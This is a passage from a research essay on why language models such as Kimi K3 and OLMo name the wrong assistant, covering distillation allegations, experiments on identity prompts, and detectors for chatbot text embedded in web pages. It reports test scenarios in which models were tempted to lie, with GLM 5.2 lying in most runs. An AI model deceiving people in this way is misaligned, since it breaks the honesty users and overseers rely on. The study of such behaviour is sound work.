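Other counts were lower. A user quoted by thezvi in *On Kimi K3* put the rate at 1 in 10. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 claimed to be Claude in 7 of 48 samples (15%), while a Qwen model and a GPT model never did in 48 samples each. Most of K3's claims came in response to a single phrasing of the question, so the 4 in 10 and the 7 in 48 don't conflict, especially since a result of 4 in 10 is compatible with a true rate between about 17%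 and 69%.

On July 20, K3 named itself correctly in all ten answers to the direct question, and the researchers got no claims to be Claude in 40 answers across four conditions. If each of the 40 answers had a 15% chance of containing such a claim, the chance of getting none would be about 0.15%. This assumes that the claim was equally likely in all four conditions. For the ten direct answers alone, a model that claims to be Claude 15% of the time would have about a 20% chance of never doing so. The researchers suspected that Moonshot had changed how it served the model.

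The service may have been adding text to users' requests from the start. On release day, Willison sent K3 a prompt that OpenAI's tokenizer counts as 10 tokens, and the service counted 95. The extra 85 could have been a hidden system prompt. If that prompt contained Kimi's name, K3 was claiming to be Claude despite it. If it didn't, adding the name would have been an easy way to stop the claims. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by July 27, which would let testers run K3 without any added prompt.

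Greenblatt also prefilled K3's answer, which means he wrote the beginning and let K3 continue. K3 then completed identifiers such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which programmers use to request a particular version of Claude. Claude models don't give these identifiers when they describe themselves, so K3 probably didn't learn them from Claude's introductions in ordinary chats. People who suspect distillation take this as a sign that Moonshot trained on logs labelled with the model's identifier.

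These identifiers also appear outside logs, in Anthropic's documentation and in public code that calls Claude, and web crawls collect both. A model trained on a lot of such code could complete the identifier once someone else has started the sentence. Greenblatt's comparison with Qwen is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Qwen may have been trained on the same web pages but trained better on its own name.

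**Telling a model that it is Claude.** The experiment on LessWrong then added one line to the system prompt to give each model a different identity. The researchers reasoned that a model told to be Claude should behave more like Claude if it had learned Claude as a separate character, but should change little besides the name it gives if it had learned only the name. They gave the models scenarios that tempted them to lie and counted a few expressions in the answers. "With you" in the table refers to openings such as "I want to be direct with you".

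| Share of answers containing | "With you" opening | "Genuinely" | "I appreciate" | Em dash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 92% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 37% | 0% | 92% |
| GLM 5.2, no name given | 12% | 28% | 11% | 54% |
| GLM 5.2, told it is Claude | 42% | 69% | 61% | 93% |
| Kimi K3, no name given | 11% | 56% | 21% | 95% |
| Kimi K3, told it is Claude | 11% | 48% | 23% | 92% |

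Kimi's style hardly changed. Its normal answers used the "with you" opening about an eighth as often as Sonnet's did, which is evidence against the explanation that it had nothing to change because its normal character was already Claude. When told it was Claude, it said so in only half of the runs.

GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, introduced itself correctly in every run without a system prompt, but it changed much more when told that it was Claude. It adopted some of Sonnet's expressions and greatly overused others. "I appreciate" appeared in 61% of its answers, compared with 1% of Sonnet's. This looks like an exaggerated impression of Claude, which one might expect from a model that had read people describing and mocking Claude, so it is some of the better evidence that embedded text matters. However, the researchers picked the expressions by hand, and GLM might be accurately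 copying an older Claude model that wrote differently.

GLM's other changes had less to do with Claude. With an empty system prompt, it lied in 63% to 69% of runs. Telling it that it was Claude lowered this to 22%, but giving it any assistant's name lowered it to between 20% and 40%, and a prompt with only the date lowered it to 43%. On topics that the Chinese government censors, telling GLM that it was Claude raised its uncensored answers from 17% to 85%, but saying only that its developer was in the West raised them to between 62% and 81%. Without these comparisons, a researcher could easily have mistaken both changes for evidence that GLM had learned Claude's values.

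Observers disagree about how much K3 resembles Claude. One user thezvi quotes noticed that K3's reasoning ends with decisions about formatting, as Claude's does. Jan Betley found that K3, like Claude, gives a lower probability of the AI bubble bursting when the question is about investing in Anthropic. Greenblatt thought K3 talked about its values like Claude but reasoned more like OpenAI's models. He also found that when K3's hidden reasoning named a creator it should avoid claiming, it named OpenAI three times as often as Anthropic. That fits the earlier guess that some developers specifically train their models not to say "ChatGPT".

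### The distillation dispute

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, payment methods and other metadata rather than through what the companies' models called themselves.

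If the figure of 3.4 million exchanges for Moonshot is right, it is small for pretraining but very large for post-training. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, the total is 3.4 billion tokens, about 0.02% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek V3 was trained on. But the whole first stage of post-training in *Alignment Pretraining* used only about two million conversations. If Moonshot trained on the text, 3.4 million exchanges are easily enough to give a model a strong association with Claude.

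Training on Claude's answers is less certain to teach a model the name. According to Anthropic, Moonshot targeted coding, data analysis, computer vision and tool use, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Few answers to such requests begin with "I'm Claude". DeepSeek allegedly also had Claude grade answers, and a grade contains no name. The name could still come from system prompts saved with the answers, or from a style that the model associates with Claude.

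A distiller could also replace "Claude" with "Kimi" throughout the data before training, so a model can be distilled without ever claiming to be its teacher. Some people therefore doubt that Kimi's claims to be Claude come from distillation, since a company trying to hide it would be unlikely to forget such a simple step. I find this unconvincing as a defence of Moonshot, because companies make simple mistakes and replacing the name doesn't remove Claude's style.

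The dispute grew after K3's release. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). He cited information held by the US government and described an internal Moonshot platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. A day later, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers thought the claim lacked evidence, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

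Most of the replies concern how much distillation helped. Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published on Interconnects, responds to Anthropic's February post and points out that "distillation" now mostly means training on synthetic data from a stronger model, though it originally meant matching that model's whole probability distribution. One reader summarised Lambert's argument as saying that the effect on Chinese companies is real but mixed, and that DeepSeek's use of Claude was negligible. The same reader complained that Anthropic's ban on using Claude to build competitors restricts everyone, including American academics. A 2026 memo from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the American campaign as a defence of American interests.

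Even if these replies are all right, K3 could still have got the name "Claude" from Anthropic's outputs. Gavin Leech, whom thezvi quotes, guessed that distillation from Claude explains 15% of K3's unusually large benchmark gains. He attributed only 3 of those 15 percentage points to imitating Claude's answers, and the other 12 to using strong models such as Claude to grade or select training data. Imitation might therefore have contributed little to the benchmark gains, but the imitated answers could still include many in which Claude introduces itself by name.

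The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic has since accused Moonshot of secretly passing nearly 300,000 requests from Kimi users to Claude through 5,380 fake accounts, and of then training Kimi on the answers. If the accusation is true, Claude was answering some Kimi users, so "I'm Claude" would have been true in those conversations, and training would not be needed to explain it. China's commerce ministry had earlier said that accusations of industrial-scale distillation had no factual or legal basis.

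Forwarded requests are unlikely to explain most of the answers in the identity experiment, because those answers didn't sound much like Claude. Forwarding also can't explain why a model gives the wrong name when testers run it on their own computers. But it is another possible cause to rule out when a test goes through a company's service.

### Tracing OLMo's claims

OLMo should be the easiest model to investigate because its training data is public. Its Instruct models were post-trained as well as pretrained, so their claims to be ChatGPT could come from either stage. No published study seems to have traced these claims to their source.

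At least one lead comes from Lambert's *How distillation is used today*, which lists a paper on Olmo 3 and notes its use of OpenThoughts, a post-training dataset of worked reasoning. Datasets like this often contain text from other companies' models. But the entry doesn't show that OpenThoughts mentions ChatGPT or that it influenced the OLMo models in the survey.

A researcher could begin by searching the post-training data for answers in which the assistant names ChatGPT or OpenAI. The search should separate the assistant's answers from users' messages, since a user's request for a poem about ChatGPT gives the model no information about its own name. Many such answers would make post-training a likely cause, but it could still be the cause if there were none, because ChatGPT's style alone can make the model more likely to use the name.

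The next step would be to compare the base model with the finished one. A base model has no chat template, but it can continue a page that introduces a conversation with an unnamed AI assistant. If the base model produced the name "ChatGPT" 50% of the time and the finished model produced it 95% of the time, that would suggest that pretraining made the name likely and post-training made it more likely.

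To find out why the model says it is ChatGPT more often after post-training, the researcher would have to repeat post-training with different data. If removing the answers that name ChatGPT lowers the rate from 95% to 55%, those answers caused most of the rise. If the rate only falls to 90%, she could replace all the answers written by ChatGPT with answers written by people. A fall at that point would suggest that the style of ChatGPT's answers was responsible. If the rate stays high, the explanation is probably in pretraining, and she could look at which kinds of web page supplied the name.

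### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of quoted chatbot text on the name a model gives itself. In a simple test, researchers would pretrain four groups of matched models on the same corpus, adding quotations of an assistant for the first group, descriptions of one for the second, transcripts for the third and nothing for the fourth. They would then give all the models identical post-training that never names the assistant.

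An invented assistant would work better than ChatGPT. Existing web data already contains transcripts, quotations and descriptions of ChatGPT's outputs, so even a model given no additional examples would have learned about it. Researchers could, for example, invent an assistant called Tessel, made by a company called Orrin, and generate 100,000 conversations in which Tessel sometimes mentions its name and maker. They would add these transcripts to the first model's training data, articles quoting short passages from them to the second's, and articles reporting the same passages in other words to the third's. The fourth model would get articles about something else, so that all four train on the same amount of text.

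A transcript might contain the name "Tessel" before every answer, while an article mentions it twice. If transcripts had a larger effect, either the format or the extra mentions could be responsible. One solution is to run the experiment twice, once with equal numbers of mentions to compare the formats, and once with the numbers people would naturally write. The descriptions should also vary in wording, because GPT-3 learned almost nothing from 300 copies of one description.

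A language model would have to write most of these articles, since 100,000 are too many for people to write. Its habits, and possibly its name, could then get into the data. The researchers could reduce this problem by using the same model for every group and searching its articles for real assistants' names. The post-training answers should come from people, or from a model trained only on pre-ChatGPT text.

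With access to the weights, they could measure the result without sampling many answers, by asking "What is your name?" and reading off the probability the model gives to "Tessel". They should do this in several languages and with several phrasings, since both mattered so much for K3 and Claude. They should also count the assistant's favourite expressions to see whether any group has learned its style as well as its name.

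The larger uncertainty comes from training itself, because two runs on the same data can give different models. If the results of repeated runs have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the standard error of the difference between two groups with three runs each is 5 × √(2/3), or about 4 points. The difference would have to exceed about 11 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Three runs for each of four groups would also require pretraining 12 models, whereas *Alignment Pretraining* had the budget for only one run per condition.

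Adding the documents near the end of pretraining would take much less compute, because all 12 models could share the earlier part. But in *Alignment Pretraining*, documents about badly behaved AI had a much larger effect when they came at the end, so this shortcut could exaggerate the effect of quotations. It could also change which format has the largest effect.

Another useful variation would add examples of the correct name to post-training, perhaps 10, then 100, then 1,000. If 10 examples made every group answer correctly in every language, the source of the wrong name would matter much less to developers.

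Even a clear result would give only the effect of each kind of document. To work out how much of a real model's misidentification comes from quotation, researchers would also have to estimate how many documents of each kind are in its training data by labeling a random sample of the pages that mention ChatGPT.

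## Whether a document-level human filter can catch embedded outputs

A developer who can't tell how much harm quotations do could try to avoid the problem by training only on documents that people wrote. Such a filter should remove a lot of pasted output. Its effect on quotations, descriptions and parodies depends on exactly how it defines a human-written document, and developers and researchers often leave that definition vague.

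### Setting a threshold

Dycke and colleagues give a precise version. They label each token by its origin: a person, an AI, or a mixture of the two, as when a model corrects a word that a person typed. For a document of T tokens, the AI token ratio is

ar = (number of tokens labelled AI) / T,

and the document counts as AI if ar ≥ τ. The threshold τ is a number between 0 and 1 that somebody has to choose.

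Mixed tokens don't count towards the ratio. If the columnist had asked ChatGPT to fix her grammar, the words it corrected would be mixed, and her column would still have a ratio of 0.06. Visokay and colleagues would class the corrected column as AI text, because their definition includes revision by AI.

The rule sorts the six example documents as follows.

| Threshold τ | Dropped | Kept |
|---|---|---|
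| 0.5 | B, F | A, C, D, E |
| 0.05 | A, B, F | C, D, E |
| Just above 0 | A, B, F | C, D, E |
| 0 | All six | None |

A threshold of exactly 0 is useless because every document, even one from 1950, has a ratio of at least 0. At any higher threshold, the review (C), the parody (D) and the short story (E) stay in the training set. People wrote these three documents, so the filter misses them by definition, even with a perfect detector that knows the origin of every token.

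This suits a developer who only wants to exclude model-written text. For a developer worried about misidentification, it means D passes at every usable setting.

The column (A) is also a miss by definition at most thresholds people would consider. Dycke and colleagues say plausible values typically lie between 0.1 and 0.5. The columnist would have to quote 105 tokens alongside her own 940 to reach even 0.1.

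The ratio also depends on where a document begins and ends. A crawler saves whole pages, and a forum page usually includes the replies. If gardeners wrote 2,000 tokens in answer to the tomato question (B), the document containing ChatGPT's 100 tokens grows to 2,150 tokens, and the ratio falls from 0.67 to 0.047. A developer with a threshold of 0.05 would then keep B. Pasted articles can pass the filter in the same way. If F is 1,000 tokens long and has 1,500 tokens of reader comments underneath, its ratio is 0.4, and it passes at a threshold of 0.5.

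### Origin and resemblance

All of this assumes that what matters is who produced the words. Dycke and colleagues contrast definitions based on this assumption with a second kind, which judges a text by whether it resembles human writing. The reasoning is that models often produce text that people have already written, such as a proverb or a passage from the training data, and it seems odd to call that AI text.

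In the simplest version, a researcher chooses a reference collection of human writing and a number n. A stretch of text counts as human if every run of n words in it also occurs in the collection, and as AI otherwise.

This can reverse the results for the column and the parody. A quoted line like "Ask her teacher first" would count as human with almost any large collection, even though ChatGPT produced it. The result for the opening of D depends on the settings. Its word pairs ("as an", "an AI", "AI language", "language model") were in use before ChatGPT, so with n = 2 and a large collection of older text, the opening would count as human. With n = 5, the whole phrase would have to appear in the collection, and it probably wouldn't appear in older text. But many ordinary sentences also contain five-word runs that nobody has written before, so this setting would misclassify a lot of human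 prose.

A rule based on resemblance therefore suits a developer who wants to keep out a style, and one based on origin suits a developer who has promised to keep out a company's outputs. Neither rule is designed to catch C, which reads like any other review.

*D2C-Routing* (2026) uses a scheme that comes closer to catching C. It classifies the origin of a text's content separately from the origin of its wording, which gives four classes, including one for AI content in human words. If the reviewer passes on the chatbot's restaurant tip in her own words, the passage belongs in that class. Her complaint that the chatbot apologised too often doesn't, since both the opinion and the wording are hers, so a model trained on text filtered this way could still learn from her that chatbots apologise a lot.

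### How well detectors match each definition

A real filter has only the text, so it has to infer where the tokens came from. It will therefore miss some chatbot outputs by mistake, in addition to those that a document-level filter misses by definition.

To test detectors on text of known origin, Dycke and colleagues built the AITDNA dataset. They had 99 people write in an editor that recorded every keystroke-level change and every request to one of five language models. They asked each participant for one text without AI and three with it, on subjects such as whether 16-year-olds should vote. After quality checks, 362 texts remained, 95 of them written without AI. The texts average 459 words, and about half of the tokens came from a model.

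The researchers then scored ten detectors against several definitions of AI text. The table gives F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are AI with the share of AI items that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1. Pangram is a commercial detector from the company behind Open Pangram.

| What counts as AI | Median F1 of the detectors | Pangram's F1 | Human items Pangram flagged |
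|---|---|---|---|
| Documents at least half AI | 0.74 | 0.93 | 16% |
| Sentences at least half AI | 0.69 | 0.85 | 34% |
| Passages, assuming five changes of author | 0.61 | not tested | not tested |
| Word pairs absent from human reference texts | 0.59 | 0.74 | 42% |
| AI sentences that answer the task or contain a key idea | 0.54 | 0.44 | 56% |
| AI sentences from requests for more than polishing | 0.45 | 0.25 | 60% |

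Whole documents were the easiest to classify, with a median score of 0.74, but a program that called every text AI would get the same score. Six of the ten detectors did no better than that, and they flagged as AI at least 98% of the texts that counted as human. Part of the problem was where the cut-offs were set. One of the six, Log Rank, scored the AI text higher than the human text in about 83% of pairs, so its scores did contain useful information.

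Pangram and GPTZero, another commercial detector, did much better, with F1 scores above 0.9. Their false alarms depend partly on the threshold for labeling a text as AI. At a threshold of 0.5, a text that is 40% AI counts as human, so a detector that flags it is scored as wrong, even though many developers would want it flagged.

The last two rows are the most relevant to quotation. Their definitions depend on what a sentence says or why the writer asked for it, and the commercial detectors did worse on them than on most of the others. Whether a reply is quoted or just pasted in likewise depends on how the author uses it. The words can be exactly the same, so a detector that analyzes only wording can't distinguish the two.

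AITDNA contains few quotations, if any. Its participants accepted a model's sentences into their own essays, so readers would take the words as theirs. Dycke and colleagues also discarded texts into which someone had pasted more than 60 characters from outside the editor, because they couldn't tell whether an AI had written the pasted passage. The columnist's 60 tokens would be around 250 characters, so Dycke and colleagues would have discarded her column if she had pasted them.

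### Why a short quotation is easy to miss

No study has tested quotations directly, so the closest evidence comes from documents with a small AI share. Visokay and colleagues grouped the AITDNA texts by the share of tokens that were AI-generated and counted how many each detector flagged. Among texts that were less than a quarter AI, the Pangram models flagged at least a quarter of them. Binoculars missed over half of the texts that were more than three quarters AI, so it would be a poor choice for finding 60 AI tokens in a column.

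In *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026), Bsharat, Liu and colleagues started with human-written documents and had models edit more and more of the sentences. The table shows how often two existing detectors flagged the results.

| Detector and type of text | Human original | 15% of sentences edited | 25% edited | All edited |
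|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR, essays | 29% | 34% | 36% | 56% |
| RADAR, news | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, essays | 16% | 20% | 11% | 12% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, news | 48% | 49% | 32% | 24% |

Editing 15% of the sentences changed both detectors' flag rates by no more than 5 percentage points across essays, news, government reports and scientific abstracts.

The same detectors also missed most documents that a model had edited from start to finish, so the small share of model text doesn't fully explain the misses. Fast-DetectGPT flagged human news articles twice as often as fully edited ones. The first edits were only light polishing, which keeps much of the original wording, so an unedited ChatGPT answer is probably easier to recognise.

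Suppose a simplified detector gives every human token a score of 0.1 and every chatbot token 0.9, averages them, and flags a document if the average is at least 0.5. The column scores 0.94 × 0.1 + 0.06 × 0.9, or about 0.15, so it isn't flagged. Its human text dilutes the quotation so much that the score is barely above the 0.10 it would get with no quotation. The forum post without its replies scores 0.63 and is flagged.

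Scoring a document in pieces reduces the dilution. According to *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of financial analysts' reports, Pangram splits documents of more than 400 words into overlapping windows, scores each one and combines the results. In the simplified detector, a 200-token window that contains the whole quotation scores 0.34 and passes, while a 100-token window scores 0.58 and is flagged. If the quotation is split evenly between two consecutive 100-token windows, both score 0.34 and the detector misses it again.

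A document-level filter then needs a cutoff for how many flagged windows make a document count as AI text. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) classifies a book's AI text as "light" if Pangram flags up to 25% of its windows and "substantial" if it flags more. If we divide the column into ten windows of 100 tokens and the detector flags one, 10% of its windows are flagged, though only 6% of its tokens came from ChatGPT. The column would count as light, and a developer who dropped only the substantial cases would keep it.

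Some detectors also have a "mixed" label, but the label doesn't determine what to do with the document. *MixDetect* (2026) points out that such methods give one label or score to the whole text, without measuring how much AI was involved in each part. Other detectors judge single sentences or words.

Detectors can disagree even about articles that are supposed to be clear cases. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI, and GPTZero labelled 108 of them as human.

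### False alarms on parody and discussion

A detector could also make the opposite mistake and flag D or E as AI text. No published test seems to have measured how often detectors flag human parodies of chatbots, or human writing about them, so the evidence is indirect.

*Style as a Confound* (2026) shows that detector scores can change when only the style does. The study ran 13 detectors on 135,389 pairs of academic documents, each a text before and after professional editing. Some detectors gave the edited version a lower AI score and others a higher one, and the size of the change was related to the amount of editing. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) warns that some detectors often flag formulaic human text.

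The parody (D) deliberately imitates ChatGPT's formulaic disclaimers and bulleted advice, so it seems more likely than most human text to be falsely flagged. But parodists also exaggerate and add jokes, which makes their writing harder to predict, so a detector that relies on predictability might not flag it. The story (E) is at less risk if its chatbot doesn't sound like a real one. There is no obvious reason for a detector to flag C.

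A developer who wants to remove D might welcome the false alarm, but relying on such errors would be an unreliable way to remove parodies. A filter that reacts to formulaic wording could also remove human-written recipes and legal notices.

### What a strict threshold costs

False alarms matter most when the target is rare. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the example of a detector that flags 95% of AI essays and 5% of human ones. If 1% of 10,000 essays are AI-generated, the detector flags 95 of the 100 AI essays and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only about 16% of the flagged essays are AI-generated.

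The same thing happens with quotations. Suppose a corpus has a million human documents, each 1,000 tokens long, and the developer has already removed all the pasted articles. If one in a hundred documents quotes 60 tokens from a chatbot, as the column does, the corpus contains 600,000 chatbot tokens. The developer wants to remove them with a threshold of 0.05.

Suppose a real detector flags 25% of documents with quotations, in line with the lowest group in Visokay and colleagues' test. In their data, Open Pangram falsely flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, although they had set its cut-off to flag 1% of human text in a benchmark. Pangram 4, a newer commercial version, falsely flagged only 2 of 20,100 old pages, or about 0.01%.

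| Detector | Documents with quotations dropped | Other documents dropped | Chatbot tokens removed | Human tokens lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10,000 | 0 | 600,000 | 9.4 million |
| Flags 25%, with 4.5% false alarms | 2,500 | 44,550 | 150,000 | 46.9 million |
| Flags 25%, with 0.01% false alarms | 2,500 | 99 | 150,000 | 2.4 million |

Even the perfect detector removes about 16 human tokens for every chatbot token, because dropping a column also drops its 940 human tokens. With a 4.5% false alarm rate, the ratio is 313 to 1, and only about 5% of the dropped documents contain a quotation. Both imperfect detectors leave three quarters of the chatbot tokens in the corpus.

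In general, if a share π of the documents contain quotations, r is their AI token ratio, and the detector flags a share s of them and a share f of the rest, the number of human tokens lost per chatbot token removed is

cost = [(1 − r)sπ + f(1 − π)] / (rsπ).

The second term in the numerator is the human text lost to false alarms. With these numbers, false alarms remove less human text than the correctly flagged columns do only if f is below about 0.24%. Pangram 4's rate is well below that, so a developer who could afford it would lose little human text to false alarms. But it is priced by the word, and Visokay and colleagues found it too expensive to run on their full sample of 5.1 million pages, while a pretraining corpus can have billions.

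The errors would also be uneven. Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of old pages that contained both English and another language. Its false alarms tended to come from the same websites, which suggests that it was reacting to page templates. A developer who used it as a filter could lose most of the pages from a good site.

### The case for keeping these documents

The 9.4 million human tokens that a perfect filter removes would also be unusual. They come from people who have used a chatbot and are telling others what it did, and older text can't contain such accounts. The columnist explains whether ChatGPT's advice made sense for her daughter. On the gardening forum, people who have grown tomatoes for years may point out what the chatbot got wrong, and training on the page would include the mistake together with the correction.

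A strict threshold would also lead the developer to drop a column that quoted ChatGPT accurately but keep it if the columnist had invented the quotation. The remaining text about chatbots would include parodies and made-up conversations but hardly any real quotations to compare them with.

Human testimony about AI isn't always fair or accurate. People are more likely to post a chatbot's answer when it is absurd, so a model trained on these posts could overestimate how often chatbots fail. *Alignment Pretraining* found that text about AI in a model's training data can also affect how the model behaves. That is a reason to look at what people write about AI, but whether a document quotes 60 tokens of chatbot output is a poor guide to this. A strict filter would still keep descriptions of AI that quote no output, and these could have the same effect.

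None of this helps a developer who has promised to use no chatbot output at all, because even one quoted sentence breaks the promise. Most other developers would probably do better with a threshold near 0.5. That drops articles like F and keeps columns like A, which preserves nearly everything their authors wrote. It works less well for forum posts like B, which would be kept or dropped depending on how many people had replied.

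## Finding the quoted passage, and other ways to remove embedded text

A developer who wants to keep the columnist's 940 tokens and remove ChatGPT's 60 has to find where the quotation starts and ends. Researchers have built programs for a closely related task called span-level detection, which identifies which sentences or passages in a document a model wrote.

### How span-level detection works

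The program splits the document, usually into sentences, and scores each one for how likely it is that a model wrote it. It then adjusts the scores using the neighbouring sentences, because a single sentence contains little evidence, and puts a boundary wherever the label changes from human to AI or back. For example, anyone could have written "It depends on her age", but ChatGPT is a more likely source if the sentences on both sides sound like ChatGPT.

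In *SenFlow*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) first run the whole document through a small Llama model that they tuned to imitate the chatbots they want to detect. For each sentence, they record how predictable its tokens were and a numerical summary of its content. A second network then combines each sentence's data with that of nearby sentences and of the three most similar sentences anywhere in the document. In training, this network learned to give 83% of the weight to the nearby sentences and 17% to the similar ones.

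The last step, called a conditional random field, chooses the labels for all the sentences together. SenFlow's version learned to favour keeping the same label over switching by a factor of about 2.5. In a simplified version, the score of a set of labels is

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N × 2.5^k,

where pᵢ is the probability of the label chosen for sentence i, and k is the number of neighbouring pairs with the same label.

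Suppose ChatGPT wrote the middle three of five sentences, and their separate probabilities of being AI text are 0.1, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.1. A cut-off of 0.5 would miss the third sentence. If the program labels that sentence human, there are no matching pairs, and the score is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.31. If the program labels the sentence AI, the product falls to 0.21, but two matching pairs raise the score to 1.3, the highest of any combination of labels.

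The same rule makes very short quotations harder to detect. A single quoted sentence between clearly human ones requires two switches, so the program labels it AI only if p/(1 − p) is above 2.5², meaning p is above 0.86. SenFlow's real scores are more complicated. Luo and colleagues found that its lead over the best earlier system was largest on AI sentences surrounded by human ones, but many of those sentences were in longer AI passages than a columnist would usually quote.

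### Results, and the missing quotations

Luo and colleagues built 16,000 test documents from medical papers and BBC news articles. They removed about 30% of the sentences, in one to three blocks per document, and had DeepSeek V3.2 or Kimi K2 fill the gaps. They averaged the F1 scores for human and AI sentences. SenFlow scored 0.940 when its training data covered both subjects and both models, 0.868 on text from a model it hadn't trained on, and 0.811 on a new subject. Binoculars scored 0.667 on single sentences.

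Part of this success may come from sentence length. DeepSeek's sentences were about half as long as the human ones around them, and Kimi's were about a third shorter. A columnist who trims a chatbot's answer could easily remove that clue.

Teja, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *DAMASHA*, checked whether a detector finds whole passages. They compared each marked passage with the true one using

overlap = (tokens in both passages) / (tokens in either passage).

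If an AI passage is 60 tokens long and a detector marks 60 tokens but starts 20 tokens too late, 40 tokens are in both passages and 80 are in at least one, so the overlap is 40/80, or 0.5. The best model tested labelled 98.28% of tokens correctly but found only 45.7% of AI passages, even when an overlap of 0.3 was enough to count. When the required overlap was 0.9, it found 37.2%.

These figures can both be true because high token accuracy is easy to achieve. A program that labelled the entire column human would get about 94% of its tokens right without finding the quotation. One wrong token in the middle of a passage can also split it into two pieces that each overlap poorly with the original. Most of the test texts contained deliberate misspellings, invisible characters or similar tricks, so results on ordinary web pages might be better.

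A third study, *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Text Using Sentence-Level Segmentation* (Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues, 2025), measured how far the predicted boundary was from the true one. In texts that a person started and a model finished, its system missed by an average of 8.47 words, compared with 15.55 for the best earlier system. On student essays with up to three changes of author, it scored an F1 of 0.806 for finding the boundaries. An error of eight or nine words is small in a long essay, but at both ends of the columnist's quotation, which is only about 45 words long, it would mislabel about 17 words.

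None of the datasets in these three papers seems to include quotations attributed to a chatbot. Their builders had models continue a human text or replace some of its sentences, and Luo and colleagues told the models to write sentences that fitted naturally. The columnist wants her quotation to stand out, which could make it easier to detect. But it makes up only 6% of her column, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test shares of 5% to 10%. The benchmarks also don't show whether a detector would mistake other quotations for AI text, such as a passage from the school's official policy, which would also differ sharply from the columnist's own writing.

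### Using the marks of quotation

People who quote ChatGPT usually tell the reader, so a developer could look for a chatbot's name near a word such as "said" or "replied" and extract the text between the nearest quotation marks. This rule could find even a four-word quotation, which is far too short for a detector that relies on style.

Many forums put quotations in a block that is marked in the page's HTML. A program that looked for these blocks before extracting the text would find exactly where the tomato advice in the forum post (B) begins and ends.

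The rule also makes mistakes that a style detector might not. "OpenAI's lawyer said ChatGPT 'is not a doctor'" contains a chatbot's name, a reporting verb and a quotation, but the quoted words are the lawyer's. Scare quotes cause similar errors. The rule also misses quotations that have lost their quotation marks or whose attribution was in a caption, and it misses the pasted article (F), which has none of the cues the rule uses.

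It would also mark a quotation the columnist made up. That is an error for a developer who has promised to exclude ChatGPT's output, but it might help one who wants to keep a new model from learning ChatGPT's introductions.

The cues could identify documents that probably quote a chatbot, and a detector could then estimate where the quotation ends if the closing mark is missing. Nobody appears to have tested this combination on chatbot quotations.

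### Can a classifier recognise mention?

A developer could also ask a language model whether a page's writer is using a sentence or only mentioning it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested this on replies to hate speech and misinformation. Such replies often repeat the claim they reject, as in "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes". GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20.00% of the replies to hate speech and 23.44% of the replies to misinformation.

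GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.89% of these replies when looking for hate speech and 10.21% when looking for misinformation. Errors were more common in replies with quotation marks. Among replies to misinformation, it wrongly flagged 25.00% of those with quotation marks and 9.84% of those without. Gligorić and colleagues had expected this, because people who quote word for word tend to repeat harsher language. For hate speech, the rates were 28.57% and 7.23%, but judging by these percentages, only seven of the replies contained quotation marks.

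Explaining the distinction to GPT-4, giving it examples and asking it to reason step by step reduced the false alarms to 1.55% for hate speech and 4.18% for misinformation. It still caught 77.61% of real hate speech, compared with 80.00% before.

Models have improved a lot since GPT-4. The four classifiers in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) all score above 0.95 on HateCheck, a set of tests for hate speech detection. The score is the average of a classifier's accuracy on hateful texts and its accuracy on harmless ones, known as balanced accuracy, so it doesn't show how many errors involve quotations. A classifier could wrongly flag nearly 10% of the harmless texts and still score above 0.95. *Speaking of Language* (2026) still lists distinguishing mention from use as an open research question, along with sensitivity to quotations whose views the speaker may not share.

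The errors may be different for chatbot quotations. GPT-4 had particular trouble with replies that mentioned COVID vaccines, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious about the subject. "I am a language model trained by OpenAI" isn't a sensitive statement, but an OpenAI model used as the classifier might have more trouble recognising it as somebody else's words.

### Deleting, masking or labelling the passage

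Once a developer has found ChatGPT's 60 tokens, the simplest option is to delete them. The model then can't learn their wording, but the text may go straight from "ChatGPT replied" to "I thought that was sensible", with nothing for "that" to refer to.

Loss masking keeps the passage as context but doesn't train the model to predict it. The training penalty becomes

L = −Σᵢ mᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

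where mᵢ is 0 for a quoted token and 1 for any other. With the earlier invented penalties, the column's total falls from 2,940 to 2,820. The model still reads the advice when it predicts the columnist's reaction. It also still trains on her description of ChatGPT, and on any of ChatGPT's phrases that she repeats in her own sentences without the detector noticing.

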